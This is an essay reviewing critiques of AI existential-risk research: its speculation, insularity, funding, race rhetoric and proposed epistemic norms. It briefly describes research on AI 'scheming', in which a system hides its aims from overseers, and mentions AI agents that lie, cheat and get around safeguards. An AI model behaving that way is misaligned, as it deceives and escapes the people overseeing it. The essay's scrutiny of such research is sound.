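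Many of the articles treated machines and people as rivals, and took success at games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A sizable share linked loss of control to consciousness or sentience, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Calculations of dates and probabilities were very common, but almost no article considered chips, investment or politics. Bareis and colleagues report all this as "many" or "few", without counts, so "many" could mean 30 articles or 60.

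Some published claims about AI risk are hard to reconcile. One article argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another speculates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Both passed peer review, and nothing anyone can observe today would require either to be retracted.

Most of this is missing evidence rather than error. An article that ignores the supply of chips may still reach the right conclusion. Two of the habits are faults of reasoning: inferring general ability from a narrow test, and assuming that consciousness will appear once there is enough computing power. The second matters less than it seems to, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. Bareis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful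 worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. They had already said that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and a lack of evidence for a danger doesn't make it implausible.

The sample also misses a lot of research. Safety researchers often publish on preprint servers and forums, and much of the work on chips, treaties and competition between states was published after the search or appeared in think-tank reports.

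Even so, a field that cannot refute anything keeps its false claims along with its true ones. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are true. If tests reject 80 per cent of the false claims and mistakenly reject 10 per cent of the true ones, 18 true claims and 16 false ones survive, so a surviving claim is more likely to be true than not. Without tests, all 100 survive, and a claim that people have repeated for twenty years is no more likely to be true than when it was first made.

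Some claims about AI risk can be tested. The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote one of the few sceptical articles among the 81, argues that an explosion of machine intelligence would need sustained growth, and that hardware progress and research productivity are slowing. Researchers can measure both. They can also measure AI's progress directly, and METR's figures on task length show it speeding up, although shortages of resources could still stop it later. The dated predictions in *AI 2027* could also be checked.

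Experiments alone don't remove the problem. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a paper about research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers. The paper compares this research to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. Several teams reported that their animals could form sentences, but one scientist who studied recordings of his own chimpanzee concluded that it was mostly copying its teachers. The critics of scheming research say that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who had already argued that very powerful AI could come soon. People with that view may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics take the danger seriously and want more careful experiments.

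### Who decides what to study

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. They study four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and ends up at a company that builds language models. They argue that the community fuses its moral convictions with its factual claims, and that outsiders need to understand this before they can evaluate those claims.

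That is useful to know, but explaining how people came to believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. A similar explanation would fit political scientists, who learn causal identification in graduate school from professors who later help decide who gets hired. On LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, one reader replied that they could not find the paper's main takeaway in its introduction.

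Money also ties the community together. According to Transformer, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers defend their closeness mainly on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the most advanced models have changed. Others gave the computer scientist David Krueger explanations more than defences, saying that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, or did not know how to write a machine learning paper.

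Agreement inside such a group is weaker evidence than it looks. If n people make estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. Twenty researchers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can never bring the figure above 2. If the correlation were 0.2, the same twenty would be worth 4.2. Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety, but people who share funders, forums and houses probably share some mistakes.

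Tolerance for speculation is only one cause of this narrowness, and perhaps not the main one. Krueger says that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe", and federal agencies have had little interest in funding it, so researchers turned to the donors who cared about it. Strict standards in other fields may therefore have helped create the closed community that scholars in those fields now criticise.

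Fashions also take hold in thoroughly experimental work. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, attracted a rush of money and students. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. The researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the field's appeal by free pizza, students' need for advisers, and funders' need for people to fund.

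In *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the community's values have shaped its definition of existential risk. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines hope for a future of enhanced or digital successors to humanity, pursuit of the largest possible total of well-being, and overwhelming weight on the far future. Under Bostrom's early definition, permanently failing to reach the highest feasible level of technology counts as an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably find it strange that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

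The numbers in this approach can overwhelm any evidence. In one of Bostrom's examples, there is a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, then saves

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives

in expectation. About 10¹⁰ people are alive today. Someone who accepts the first number will put extinction ahead of any present problem, even if the estimate of how much a project reduces the risk is wrong by a factor of a trillion.

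But concern about AI does not depend on this arithmetic. A person who gave no weight to future generations and put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would still expect about 400 million deaths among people now alive. Cremer and Kemp think people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad. Their criticism is stronger when the probabilities are tiny, or when the question is what people should give up to reduce a risk.

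Cremer and Kemp worry particularly that an aspiring autocrat could use the remedies discussed in the field. Bostrom, for example, has discussed a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. As a precedent, Cremer and Kemp cite the United States, where fear of nuclear war helped to justify great secrecy and gave one person the power to launch the weapons. They also complain that the field rarely asks how to stop a dangerous technology. That complaint is now dated, because the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and researchers have since modelled when a pause would hold.

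Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their values openly and to study the likelihood of a catastrophe separately from its severity. They also want citizens' assemblies to judge proposed policies. An assembly could reasonably decide what risks people are willing to run, and a more varied group of researchers would probably make errors that are less correlated, but neither could supply the missing data on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

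### Does superintelligence crowd out other problems?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This assumes that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other.

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the related argument that Washington is preoccupied with reaching AGI first, when it should be helping government and industry to use the AI that already exists. Researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so a race to reach it has no clear finish line. Electricity took well over a century to get from Benjamin Franklin's experiments to ordinary homes, and no country managed to keep the benefits for itself. China plans to spread AI through its industries by 2027. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is close to Ding's theory that spreading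 a technology matters more than inventing it. They want the United States to train civil servants to use AI, modernise the government's data systems and spend billions of dollars on procurement.

The essay does not show that talk of AGI has deprived the country of any of this. It also concedes that spending on chips, electricity and research would serve both goals, so they compete less than its title implies. Its doubts about AGI rested partly on the weaknesses of AI models in 2025, such as shallow reasoning, and a mathematician working with Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. But adoption could be slow even if the models are very good.

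The essay is also mostly aimed at people who want to build AGI first, and only partly at people who fear it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that companies' constant promises that AGI is months or weeks away are "tilting the scales" in other debates about AI. If AGI is crowding out other subjects, company publicity may be a bigger cause than risk research.

Political scientists have tested one version of the claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about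 present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

The stories about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in all groups thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

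One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, enough for tests at the usual 5 per cent level to produce three or four apparent discoveries even if every hypothesis were false. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study.

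This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect a reader's opinions a few minutes later, but it cannot rule out an effect from years of coverage. It also measures public concern rather than funding or research. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but grant-makers have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings.

The available funding figures do not settle the question. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for risks from AI by December 2021, not all of it for existential risk, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics. They argue that AI gets priority partly because it is so speculative, since data limit what anyone can claim about climate change, while people can always imagine a way for an unbuilt machine to kill everyone. That may be true, but the grants don't show where the money would have gone otherwise. Without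 the worry about superintelligence, some of it might have gone to pandemics, and probably very little to algorithmic bias.

### Talking a race into existence

Talk about AGI could also do harm by making governments race. Imagine that each of two governments scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. If q is the chance it gives to the rival holding back, then holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). It should hold back only if

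3q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/2.

Two governments that each put q, the probability that the other will hold back, at 0.6 will both hold back. If speeches about an unavoidable race lower both estimates to 0.4, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that the speeches were right. The speeches can have this effect only because the game is a trust dilemma; in a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would race whatever they expected of each other.

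Talk of a race has reached Washington. A congressional commission on relations with China argued in its 2024 report that the United States needed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Days before Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Trump that AGI would arrive during the coming term. Horowitz and Kahn write that such declarations "have clearly had an effect".

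The evidence for that is weaker than they suggest. The commission reported before Altman's conversation with Trump, and it exists to study competition with China, so it might have recommended a race anyway. Politicians who use a company's phrases may have adopted them to justify something they already wanted.

Warnings about AI's dangers can also encourage a race to build it. Transformer argues that company leaders first say AI could be catastrophic, then say they must therefore build it before less careful people do. Risk researchers supplied part of that argument, though most of them were trying to prevent a race.

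The missile gap is a better-documented case of a country racing because of a false belief. But that belief came from official intelligence estimates, which carry more weight than a chief executive's predictions. Historians could also compare those estimates with Soviet decisions once the records became available, whereas most of the equivalent records about AI are still closed.

### Acting before the first case

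Defenders of speculation reply that some dangers must be handled correctly the first time. A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which deliberately excludes some good evidence, such as rumours, because people are biased and rules are easier to check than honesty. This makes science reliable but slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity, and according to the post, scientists took about eighty more years to reach anything like a consensus.

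Waiting for a first case to study is dangerous if there might be no chance to learn from it. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year compounds to about 10 per cent over ten years and 55 per cent over eighty.

AI also changes quickly enough to spoil ordinary experiments. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI.

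Still, the post argues that governments should keep scientific standards, because looser ones would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI laws. It also expresses some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's attack on risk estimates. It expresses hope that researchers can reach a consensus much faster than they did on climate, because they can now study AI agents that lie, cheat and get around safeguards.

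The weakness of the argument from irreversibility is that it works for any disaster somebody can imagine. Cremer and Kemp mention a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but if the promised reward is large enough, a simple calculation favors handing over the wallet. They suggest that the field set a threshold of plausibility and spend little effort on risks that fall below it. Some responses may also be irreversible, such as a surveillance state built to prevent a catastrophe. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to act before the first case, but people still need good arguments and whatever evidence they can get to decide which speculative dangers deserve action.

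### Stricter rules for the field

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for the field. Among other things, researchers would release their data and code or explain what they withheld, report failed results, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. They would also list what they don't know and have an independent team try to refute any major safety claim. The demands rise with the stakes. In exploratory work, researchers would mainly have to label conjectures clearly, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify releasing a system or passing a law would have to meet all eight principles.

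In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. In a second exercise, Navaie scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the accompanying table gives it an average of 1 in two of the four groups. Navaie also acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that papers with higher scores are more reliable.

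The rules would help most with weak claims about systems that already exist. Outsiders could repeat an experiment on AI scheming and look for a more mundane explanation of the result. The rules would help less with the articles that Bareis and colleagues reviewed. An article about future superintelligence would be subject to only the lightest rules until somebody used it to justify a law. It would then need an independent check, which is impossible for a system that doesn't exist. With clear labels, legislators could at least see which parts were conjecture.

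Navaie also responds to Ahmed and colleagues, arguing that published evidence would let outsiders challenge a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets to pay people to attack prominent claims. For Coefficient Giving, that would have been roughly $10–20 million of the $205 million. This would make the community's conclusions easier to dispute, but the same few donors would still choose most of the research questions.

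Adoption would be difficult because a company that submits to hostile checks on its own pays for them while its competitors move faster. Navaie therefore wants journals, funders and regulators to impose the rules on everyone. Even then, the eight principles don't cover how to divide money or attention between superintelligence and other problems, so a field could follow all of them and still neglect the harms that worried *Nature*'s editors.
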